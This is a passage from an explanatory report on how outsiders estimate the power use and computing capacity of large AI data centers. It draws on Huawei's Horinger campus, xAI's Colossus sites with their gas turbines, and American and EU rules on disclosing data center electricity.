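Sharp thermal images have also been scarce. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* puts the resolution of Landsat, the American public satellite program, at around 100 meters, so a large data center covers only a few pixels. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign research group is unlikely to get permission to fly one over Huawei's campus. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger mentions no thermal images.

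### What the analysts saw and what they assumed

The timeline combines observations with less direct evidence:

| Date | Newly running building | Main evidence | Total IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 | Moving fans | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 | Moving fans | 170 | 81,000 |
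| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 | Local government notice | 216 | 104,000 |

The first three dates are when a satellite took the picture, so each building may have started weeks or months earlier. The timeline has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026. The load also would have risen gradually, since owners normally install and switch on servers over time.

The date for Building 2 is based on a local government announcement that the building had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that construction was finished, which fits the August images, and allowed three more months for installing servers.

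The power figures also depend on the share of racks in use, which satellite images can't show. The cooling on the four buildings could support 286 MW, but the forecast for all four is 216 MW because the analysts assumed that about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment. That is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, which has 62 computing centers according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Huawei's own rate could be quite different. The three running buildings are estimated to have 170 MW of IT power, but they would have about 224 MW if their racks were full and 112 MW if the racks were half full.

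Huawei makes the chips, so it might fill its own flagship site first. But chips are scarce in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* argues that the country can build a gigawatt data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The article says Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in a year. At the roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip that the Horinger estimates imply, a year's shipments would need only about 1.2 GW.

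The 170 MW figure is the capacity of the installed equipment. The average load is probably lower, as it was for the H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied. Epoch AI normally uses a peak overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4, which would put the site's maximum load on the grid between 204 and 238 MW. If the site had run at 238 MW throughout October, it would have used less than 2 percent of the electricity that China reported for internet data services that month.

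### From megawatts to chips

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a data center's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. The Horinger case supports their claim about chips. Cottier and Bye could not see any, so they inferred the type from estimates of which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building started running. They concluded that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

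The estimate of Horinger's chip count was checked against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but half that share would be too. The 90 percent confidence interval for the site's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is wider than the usual error in the power estimate.

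Dividing the power by the computing capacity gives:

170 MW ÷ 81,000 = 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent

Real H100s need less power. The rule of thumb of 1 kilowatt per H100 isn't directly comparable with the Horinger figure, because it is close to average draw and the Horinger figure is a capacity. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts of capacity, based on maximum server power and the usual allowance for other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a similar 1.5 kilowatts in an example. A Huawei chip at Horinger therefore needs about as much power as an H100, but Cottier and Bye put the 910C's performance at only 0.76 of an H100.

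Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia that probably uses the 910C, and Epoch AI's *Vantage TX1* (2026) covers one in Texas with Nvidia's newer B200. Their ratios follow from the published power and computing estimates:

| Site or hardware | Chip | Kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 2.1 | 480 |
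| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 1.8 | 560 |
| Nvidia H100 servers | H100 | 1.45 | 690 |
| Vantage TX1 | B200 | 0.8 | 1,200 |

With B200s, the 170 MW at Horinger would provide about 207,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the estimate, and the cooling equipment on the roof could look the same. An analyst who knows the power but not the chips can therefore give only an upper limit on computing capacity, which at Horinger would be much too high. Computing capacity per megawatt also differs by about 15 percent between the two Inner Mongolian sites, although they seem to use the same chip, so these ratios are not exact.

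Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that connects 384 of Huawei's 910C chips, about five times as many as the competing Nvidia system has. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the whole system does almost twice as much computing as Nvidia's. It needs a great deal of electricity, which is easier to get in China than advanced chips are.

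Huawei's next building, Building 6, may do even less computing per megawatt. It was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Huawei reportedly plans to install 100,000 of its Ascend 950 chips there. With 76 percent of the racks in use, the building is forecast to add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 kilowatts for each. The newer chip would then be less efficient than the 910C on this measure, which counts only theoretical peak 8-bit operations per second and ignores memory and the connections between chips. An analyst who assumed that efficiency always improves would overestimate Building 6's computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the performance of each chip to start replacing the supply of high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint by 2028.

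### Horinger and the rest of China

The estimate is too rough to check a precise limit on computing, but it is good enough for Cottier and Bye to compare Horinger with Colossus 2. They estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Even at the top of its confidence interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much computing as Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

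Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET Bayin Ulanqab and a Huawei campus at Wuhu. A much larger site could still exist, since such a search is most likely to miss one that nobody has publicized. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data were Chinese, which reflects what open sources can confirm more than where companies are building.

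Counting data centers one by one can also produce a national estimate that doesn't depend on official electricity statistics. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found over 24 GW of capacity. Earlier published estimates had differed by a factor of 15. The new total is higher than the 13.3 GW average load that official figures imply for internet data services in October 2026, but both could be right, because data centers rarely run at full capacity and the official category probably leaves many of them out.

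## xAI's Colossus in Memphis

Colossus is a pair of AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built them, and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, now runs them under the name SpaceXAI. As at Horinger, outsiders could study Colossus in satellite images, but they could also read permits and court filings, attend public hearings and hire aircraft. They needed these other sources because xAI generated most of its own electricity with gas turbines, which the local utility did not meter.

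The city of Memphis owns the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), and the federal government owns its supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which has about 10 million customers in seven states. Memphis is therefore not a pure example of a market grid. Public bodies own the grid, as in China, but in Memphis residents could sue and reporters could obtain regulators' records.

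### Grid power, turbines and batteries

xAI put the first data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory. Utilities had suggested that it would take years to supply enough power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a history of the project by an energy-data firm. xAI brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and had the first part of the cluster running by September. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus'*, reported that MLGW was still working to meet xAI's first requests when the company announced a rapid expansion.

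By May 2025 MLGW was supplying 150 MW, 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one. It expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn through a third substation. The Federation of American Scientists saw in a satellite image that the two new substations were about the same size, and inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW. This matched MLGW's plan, so the image gave a good estimate of capacity.

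It was a poorer guide to the site's power use. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that the third substation was finished, which would give Colossus 1 a total of 300 MW of grid power. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites an August 2026 report in the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* that MLGW supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined. Both figures could be right if the site can take 300 MW but uses only half of it. The newspaper may also have used an old figure.

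The much larger Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026. Its power came from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. xAI filled the site with gas turbines on trailers and sent the electricity to the data center over its own lines. The site still has high-voltage lines to a nearby TVA gas plant, so an analyst looking only at satellite images might have assumed the public grid was supplying Colossus 2.

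| Date | Supply | Capacity (MW) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Grid, Colossus 1 | 150 | MLGW statement |
| October 2025 | Turbines, Colossus 1 | about 198 | 12 turbines in a satellite image |
| Late 2025 | Turbines, Southaven | 495 | Count of 27 turbines |
| May 2026 | Turbines, Southaven | about 1,300 | 59 turbines in satellite images |
| July 2026 | Turbines, Southaven | about 1,775 | Press report; regulators counted 69 turbines |
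| August 2026 | Grid, Colossus 2 | more than 100 | TVA board approval |
| November 2026 | Grid, Colossus 2 | almost 1,000 | Musk's announcement |

On 20 August 2026 TVA's board approved a load of "more than 100 megawatts" without disclosing the terms. On 29 November Musk announced a 500-kilovolt connection that would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power", almost ten times the board's figure. The two statements are compatible because the board gave only a minimum. The voltage also suggests a very large load, since it is more than twice what American sites above 100 MW typically use. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX as a customer, but according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), neither TVA nor SpaceX immediately answered questions about the expected peak load.

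The board's approval was for MZX Tech LLC, an xAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 property. Someone who searched TVA's records for "xAI" or "SpaceX" might have missed the approval.

xAI also installed large batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Tesla. They could let the campus disconnect from the grid for four hours when TVA asks customers to cut their demand, according to Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). Neither company has confirmed the number of batteries or published their specifications.

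Counting batteries gives only a rough idea of their power. For Colossus 1, Cleanview's timeline lists 168 Megapacks with 324 MW, while its current inventory lists 119 with about 120 MW. The timeline's figures work out to almost twice as much power per battery. Batteries also have to charge from the turbines or the grid, so adding their megawatts to the other supplies would overestimate how much power the site can use continuously.

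### Turbines permitted, present and running

The dispute over turbines at Colossus 1 began when the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a campaign group, commissioned aerial photographs in spring 2025 that showed 35 turbines on the site. The mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were in use, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat (Willison 2025, citing the *Guardian*).

Accounts differ on whether xAI had a permit at the time. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and Data Center Dynamics also gave 15 as the permitted number, compared with the 35 turbines. SELC (2025) said xAI had installed all 35 without any permits. SELC's account fits the other evidence better. xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines in January 2025, according to Gas Outlook, and the county granted one that July, according to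 Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Until then, county officials maintained that the turbines did not need a permit.

xAI began removing the extra turbines after the complaints. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October 2025 and took this as proof that xAI was keeping within its limit. The image is good evidence for that day, but checking compliance over a longer period would take repeated images.

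The same dispute followed in Southaven. Mississippi regulators treated the turbines there as mobile equipment, exempt from air permits for up to a year, because they stood on trailers. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency restated its position that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Records it obtained from regulators showed that xAI had used 18 of them since at least November. The two counts are consistent because a thermal image shows only the turbines that are hot when it is taken.

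| Date | Site | Turbines according to the company or officials | Turbines according to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 15 in use | 35 present, 33 hot |
| October 2025 | Colossus 1 | 15 permitted | 12 present |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 running | 27 present, 15 hot |
| April 2026 | Southaven | 46 present | 33 present |
| May–July 2026 | Southaven | 59 installed | 59 present |

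The April figures come from a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights group, filed with the environmental groups SELC and Earthjustice. The groups believed there were 33 turbines at Southaven, but state regulators then said there were 46. The groups' count was too low, so campaigners did not always exaggerate.

Cleanview found 59 gas turbines in satellite images from mid-May. Emails between regulators and xAI's representatives gave the same number, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). This agreement is good evidence that 59 turbines were present, but not that all of them were running. Later in July the regulators' count reached 69, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney).

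In March 2026 Mississippi approved an air permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The 59 turbines in the images were separate, temporary machines, so they are not evidence that xAI exceeded a limit of 41. In August xAI agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI to Build a Fourth Data Center in Memphis and Get Rid of "Illegal" Gas Turbines* (2026).

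### How on-site generation hides a load

A utility's meter records only the difference between what a customer uses and what it supplies for itself:

grid load = total load − on-site generation − power from batteries

A data center that uses 1,000 MW and generates 900 MW on site appears on the utility's meters as a 100 MW customer. The gap was even larger in Memphis. In summer 2026 MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW, while xAI's turbines at both sites could produce up to 1,973 MW. An analyst with complete access to MLGW's meters would have seen less than 8 percent of the supply available to the two data centers.

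On-site generation also makes the timing of grid data misleading. Colossus 2 had been operating for more than ten months when TVA connected it. If xAI moves existing chips from turbine power to the grid, TVA's load could rise by hundreds of megawatts, and an analyst might mistake the increase for a new cluster. If the owner of a grid-connected site installed turbines, the site's grid load could fall while its chips kept running.

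The evidence is also spread across two states, because the turbines burn gas in Mississippi to power computers in Tennessee. An analyst who looked only at Tennessee's records could find the data center but miss its power supply.

### Other traces of the turbines

Pipeline records could reveal a large gas-fired power site even if the electricity company knew nothing about it. Generating 1,000 MW takes about 225 million cubic feet of gas a day if the turbines convert about 35 percent of the gas's energy into electricity. But an analyst would have to look beyond the Colossus 2 data center itself, which Cleanview says has only a small domestic gas line.

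Air permits can give the number and size of the turbines. The 41 permanent units in the Mississippi permit include 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and 8 of 50 MW, for a total of about 1,240 MW. An analyst could not have told from the count alone whether they would produce 700 MW or 2,000 MW.

xAI's application also estimated that the turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A gas turbine with an efficiency of 35 percent emits about 0.57 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the expected emissions from 1,240 MW running all year are:

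1,240 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.57 tons per MWh = 6.2 million tons

The close match suggests that the application was based on nearly continuous operation at full power. That figure helps estimate the plant's capacity, but it is weak evidence of how much electricity the data center will use.

Cleanview reports that the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure had committed about 1,140 MW of turbines, or 67 percent of its order book, to xAI. SpaceX's IPO filing disclosed an agreement to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Supplier and investor documents like these show how much equipment a company is acquiring, but the machines may arrive later or go to another site.

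Unlike ordinary photographs, thermal images taken from aircraft and drones could distinguish running turbines from idle ones at both Memphis and Southaven by the heat of their exhaust. An observer would need repeated images and some idea of each turbine's output to estimate energy consumption.

The Southaven plant was hard to hide from its neighbors because it was so loud. Gaffney describes a constant drone like a plane taking off, despite a $7 million sound wall. Residents could tell that something large was running day and night, but not how many megawatts it was producing. Their complaints led journalists and lawyers to look for better evidence.

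### Current estimates for Colossus 2

Musk sometimes claimed far more capacity than the site had. Around the time Colossus 2 opened, he announced that it had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity in a satellite image, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Southaven turbines support Epoch AI's conclusion, since they could generate only 495 MW in late 2025 and Colossus 2 had no grid power. If 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a gigawatt, as the announcement implied, 350 MW would power about 190,000.

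Epoch AI now estimates that the site has grown to 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the most computing capacity of any AI data center it knows of. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, and forecast 1,531 MW for early 2027.

Epoch AI estimated these capacity figures from satellite and drone images, its model of cooling equipment and company disclosures, not from meter readings. Its usual margin is a factor of 1.4, so the true IT power could be between about 890 and 1,740 MW.

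The estimates also rely partly on the company's own statements. In notes quoted by 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running because the batteries looked complete, the turbines looked connected and Musk had posted about them. An image can show that a company's claim is impossible, as it did with the first gigawatt, but it is weaker evidence for a number that came partly from the company.

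Converting capacity into actual electricity use adds uncertainty. Epoch AI says that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, and that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. For Colossus 2, that gives a total capacity of about 1.5 to 1.9 GW and an average load of about 0.9 to 1.5 GW.

These figures are compatible with the known power supply, but the supply doesn't confirm them. The turbines at Southaven had about 1,775 MW of capacity in July, and TVA may now provide almost another gigawatt. But companies install spare turbines in case some fail, and xAI may have removed some of the temporary ones since August.

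### What outsiders learned

Outsiders learned a great deal about Colossus, mostly from local law, journalism and protest, and very little from electricity statistics. xAI advertised it as one of the largest AI systems in the world, so nobody needed electricity data to establish that it existed. A secret cluster with its own turbines would barely have appeared in the utility's figures, so outsiders would have had to notice its gas use, heat or noise.

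They located the buildings and the power plant through property records, permits and images. The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images are much better for tracking a known site than for finding a new one, because a large data center can look like an ordinary warehouse. The turbines at Southaven were more distinctive, but connecting them to a building in another state took more evidence. A resident across the street told Floodlight that she did not know xAI was coming until black fences went up.

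Estimates of size depended on several kinds of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's methods gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1, compared with an expected 300 MW. The most precise figures came from MLGW, which described how much power each substation supplied. Permits, turbine counts and cooling equipment showed that Colossus 2 had grown from hundreds of megawatts to more than a gigawatt, but they were not enough to measure its daily consumption.

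Electricity use provided almost no evidence of what the chips were doing. Gaffney reports that the company trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users. SpaceX disclosed in its share filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites.

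## Disclosure rules for data center electricity in the United States and the European Union

No national rule in the United States requires data centers to publish their electricity use, which is partly why local records mattered so much in Memphis. In November 2026 the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, proposed collecting this figure from each site through a survey and publishing only totals. The European Union (EU) has collected similar data since 2024 and also keeps individual sites' figures confidential.

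### The EIA's earlier surveys

The EIA has long had the legal power to demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption" under a 1974 law, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley cited in a letter to the agency released by Warren's office. But the agency had no complete list of data centers, and owners were reluctant to answer. When it approached 50 data centers in a pilot for its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, nine responded, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), the EIA concluded that it could not publish valid statistics on data centers without a high-quality list and the industry's cooperation.

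In January 2024 the EIA tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use for six months. It obtained emergency approval, so it could skip the public comment period that federal law normally requires for a new form. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey in February, finding that the EIA had probably failed to show an emergency. He also accepted that miners could be harmed by the cost of answering and by revealing proprietary information. The EIA settled about a week later, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment on any new version. The dispute was mainly about procedure, so the agency kept its power to run such a survey.

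The EIA had already compiled its own list of 137 mining sites from public information, with a known capacity of 10,275 MW. If all that capacity ran throughout the year, it would use:

10,275 MW × 8,760 hours = 90 TWh

That is about 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. The EIA treated this as the top of its range and used estimates of activity across the whole Bitcoin network to put the bottom at 0.6 percent. The agency found many sites without a survey, but its highest estimate of their electricity use was nearly four times its lowest.

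In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began the next attempt, a set of voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers. It asked each company about the energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and other features of at least one site. The EIA told the senators that pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good answers, and that it planned a mandatory survey afterward.

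### The survey proposed in November 2026

The EIA published its proposal in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking a little under nine hours to prepare. It will accept comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the first survey that year, covering 2026.

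The threshold is low enough to include almost any training cluster. One megawatt powers roughly 700 H100s, so the example cluster of 10,000 would easily qualify.

Owners also could not avoid the survey by splitting a cluster among neighboring buildings. The EIA's definition covers separate buildings, clearly marked areas within buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to Sun Media's *US Plans Census of Data Center Electricity Use* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra. A server room inside a bank or university could therefore count, as could a campus like Huawei's at Horinger if it were in the United States.

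According to Voltgrid News, the notice refers to energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but does not list the questions companies will have to answer. The pilots, which covered server metrics and cooling systems, are the best guide to those questions. An annual consumption figure would give a site's average load, but it would not show the peak load or whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

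The notice also leaves open whether answering will be mandatory, although the EIA had told the senators it planned a mandatory survey. If the survey were voluntary and owners responded at the rate of the 2018 pilot, the EIA would hear from about 250 of the 1,400 sites, and owners with something to hide would be among the least likely to reply.

Even a mandatory survey would not let the public look up a particular cluster. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA will publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. This law restricts the answers to statistical use, so a regulator could not use a company's form to enforce a rule. It also exempts the forms from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who deliberately leaks one can go to prison.

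A single cluster would be hard to detect in the published national total. The US Department of Energy estimates that data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, or about 176 TWh. A gigawatt cluster running all year would use about 5 percent of that. The share would be smaller today because the industry has grown. State totals would be more revealing, but statistical agencies normally withhold a total when it would reveal one company's consumption. If a state had only two data center owners, for example, each could subtract its own consumption from the total and learn the other's.

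Analysts could still use the totals to improve their estimates of individual sites, replacing some assumptions with measurements if the EIA published average consumption and capacity for large AI sites. The survey would also include data centers that companies run for themselves, many of which China's monthly series probably misses. But China publishes its figure within weeks, while a cluster that opened in January 2027 would not enter the American survey until 2028.

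### Reports from utilities and grid operators

A change to an older form could reveal more about individual sites. On 1 December 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mainly speeds up permits for energy projects. Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines, LNG terminals* (2026) reports votes of 249–176 in the House and 62–33 in the Senate. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) confirms that Congress sent the bill to President Trump, who still had to sign it.

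The bill would require utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors (cited in Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Sun Media reports that the EIA would add the new category to Form EIA-861, its annual survey of utilities, and that the category would cover several kinds of computing site.

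The EIA publishes results from Form EIA-861 for each utility by name. Suppose a rural cooperative has one data center among its customers and reports selling 876,000 megawatt-hours to data centers in a year. The site's average load would be:

876,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 100 MW

This would show that a large computing site existed, roughly where it was, and how much grid power it used. The customer might still be a Bitcoin mine, and the EIA might withhold the figure because it described a single customer. In Northern Virginia, where one utility serves many data centers, the new line would give little information about any one of them. It would also omit electricity that a data center generated for itself, which was most of Colossus 2's power until late 2026.

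Grid operators are collecting information about individual sites to keep the grid reliable. PJM proposed a registry of large users in July 2026. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that these users could lose some of their power during shortages under the plan.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales and transmission between states, rejected most of the plan in October. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, it held that cutting power to large users without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC seems to have kept the registry. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, reports that the decision will still change how PJM tracks large new users, and Sun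 Media reports that FERC approved a requirement for utilities to register customers of 50 MW or more. Utilities will send this information to PJM, but that does not make it public.

A 50 MW threshold leaves out many clusters. A site would need roughly 25,000 to 29,000 H100s to reach it, based on the usual planning allowance. The example cluster would not appear in the registry, but it would be large enough for the EIA's survey.

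| US measure | Sites covered | Recipient of the data | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power or more | EIA | Open for comment |
| Change to Form EIA-861 | Total sales to computing sites | EIA | Passed by Congress, awaiting signature |
| PJM registry | 50 MW or more | PJM | Approved by FERC |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | AI data centers above 50 MW | Environmental Protection Agency | Proposed in the House |

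Rep. Nanette Barragán's bill would require yearly reports on each data center's environmental footprint, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Sun Media also reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, has asked FERC to approve standards for data centers of 50 MW or more that connect at over 100 kilovolts. The standards concern how these sites behave on the grid, so they could give engineers better data without any of that data becoming public.

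State governments have been more active than Congress. State legislators introduced over 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and enacted more than 40, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. Only some of these concern disclosure. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a Pennsylvania bill that would require every data center to report its energy consumption to the state each year. Rules can therefore differ considerably between neighboring states.

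### What keeps site-level figures private

Utilities and regulators generally treat a customer's consumption as private. They may release a group's total only if nobody can identify one customer's share. Under a common standard, which Colorado has used, the group must contain at least 15 customers, and none may account for more than 15 percent of the total. The rule was designed to protect households and small firms, but it gives the most protection to the largest users. If a county's businesses have a combined average load of 500 MW, a 100 MW cluster among them accounts for 20 percent, and the utility cannot publish the total. With a 10 MW cluster, which accounts for 2 percent, the utility can publish the total, but nobody would notice the cluster in it.

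Developers also ask local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements before they reveal their plans. The agreements can hide the company's name, the expected load and the price of electricity until the project is hard to stop. Even afterward, a company may argue that its consumption is a trade secret. In 2021, a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centers were using in The Dalles, Oregon, and the city sued to keep the records closed. The city gave up about a year later and released figures showing that Google used more than a quarter of its water. Google kept expanding there, which suggests the secret was less valuable than the city had argued.

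Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Center Act would ban such agreements with municipalities, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The bill is probably *H.R. 8033* (2026), which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in March 2026. Like the Barragán–Beyer bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

Companies that run high-voltage networks file computer models of them with FERC every year. These models include the expected load at each major substation, so they contain much of what Charles Reeves had to reconstruct for the Urals grid. FERC restricted access to the models after the September 2001 attacks because they could help someone plan an attack on the grid. A researcher can still request them but has to explain why and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The loads are planning assumptions, not meter readings, and one substation may serve several customers.

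Connection requests are easier to obtain, at least as totals. As in Texas, however, they include duplicates and projects that nobody will build. If a developer applied to four utilities for one 300 MW site, the requests would add up to 1,200 MW of new demand. If the applications came from different subsidiaries and each utility kept its customer's name confidential, outsiders could not easily identify the duplicates.

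Ohio offers some evidence of how many requests are speculative. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, had about 30,000 MW of data center requests when state regulators approved new terms in 2025. The terms required large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had requested, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13,000 MW. Some of the 17,000 MW withdrawn may have been for real projects that developers moved to another state. But an analyst who had used the original figure to estimate future AI capacity in the area would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

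In an October 2026 filing, the US Department of Energy urged FERC to support having grid operators continuously track whether each project that applies enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. If operators published these records, outsiders could discount the queue of proposed projects by the share of past projects that had failed. The department's own aim was to charge customers for the new power plants they made necessary.

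### The EU reporting scheme

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive sets a lower reporting threshold than any of the American proposals. It covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 350 H100s. Owners had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the annual deadline has been 15 May. Germany's law covers data centers from 300 kilowatts. Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt from the EU scheme, so a military AI training cluster would not have to report.

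Each report contains almost everything an analyst would want to know about a site's size. The owner reports the location, the installed IT power, the year's total electricity consumption and the part that went to computing equipment. The owner also reports on water, waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic and server capacity. An analyst can calculate the site's average IT power directly from the computing equipment's consumption, as with measurements by China's efficiency inspectors. Owners do not have to report whether the site trains AI models.

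The European Commission publishes the results only as totals and averages for each country and for the EU. It groups sites by size, but the top group starts at 10 MW, so the example cluster would appear in the same group as one a hundred times larger. The 2024 implementing rules require the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual sites confidential, on the grounds that they affect the owners' commercial interests.

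The directive itself is more open than this, because it requires owners to publish much of the same information, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. That exception is broad enough for an owner to withhold the most useful figures, although some companies publish the efficiency of each site.

Many owners did not report. The Commission's first assessment covered about 770 data centers, a little over a third of those it thought were subject to the rules. Some owners may not have known they had to report, and some governments were late to set up their national systems, so the gap is poor evidence of deliberate concealment. Because the first EU totals were so incomplete, an analyst could not have concluded from a low national figure that a country had few data centers.

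The low response also suggests that a legal duty is not enough to produce good data quickly. If the EIA made its survey mandatory, it would have an advantage over the EU, because one agency would collect all the answers, while 27 national governments share enforcement in the EU.

### The argument over publishing site-level data

Supporters of disclosure mostly talk about grid planning and electricity bills. The best national estimates still depend on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers could use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. The estimate is based on equipment shipments, the expected consumption of each device and simulations of cooling systems. The report's scenarios range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. If total American consumption were the same in each scenario, the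 gap between the lowest and highest would be about 320 TWh, enough to run 36 one-gigawatt clusters all year.

A survey of past consumption could show whether the models start from the right level, but it could not remove most of that uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how much equipment companies will buy. A utility deciding whether to build a power plant would find a national total much less useful than data on how much power similar data centers used compared with what they had requested.

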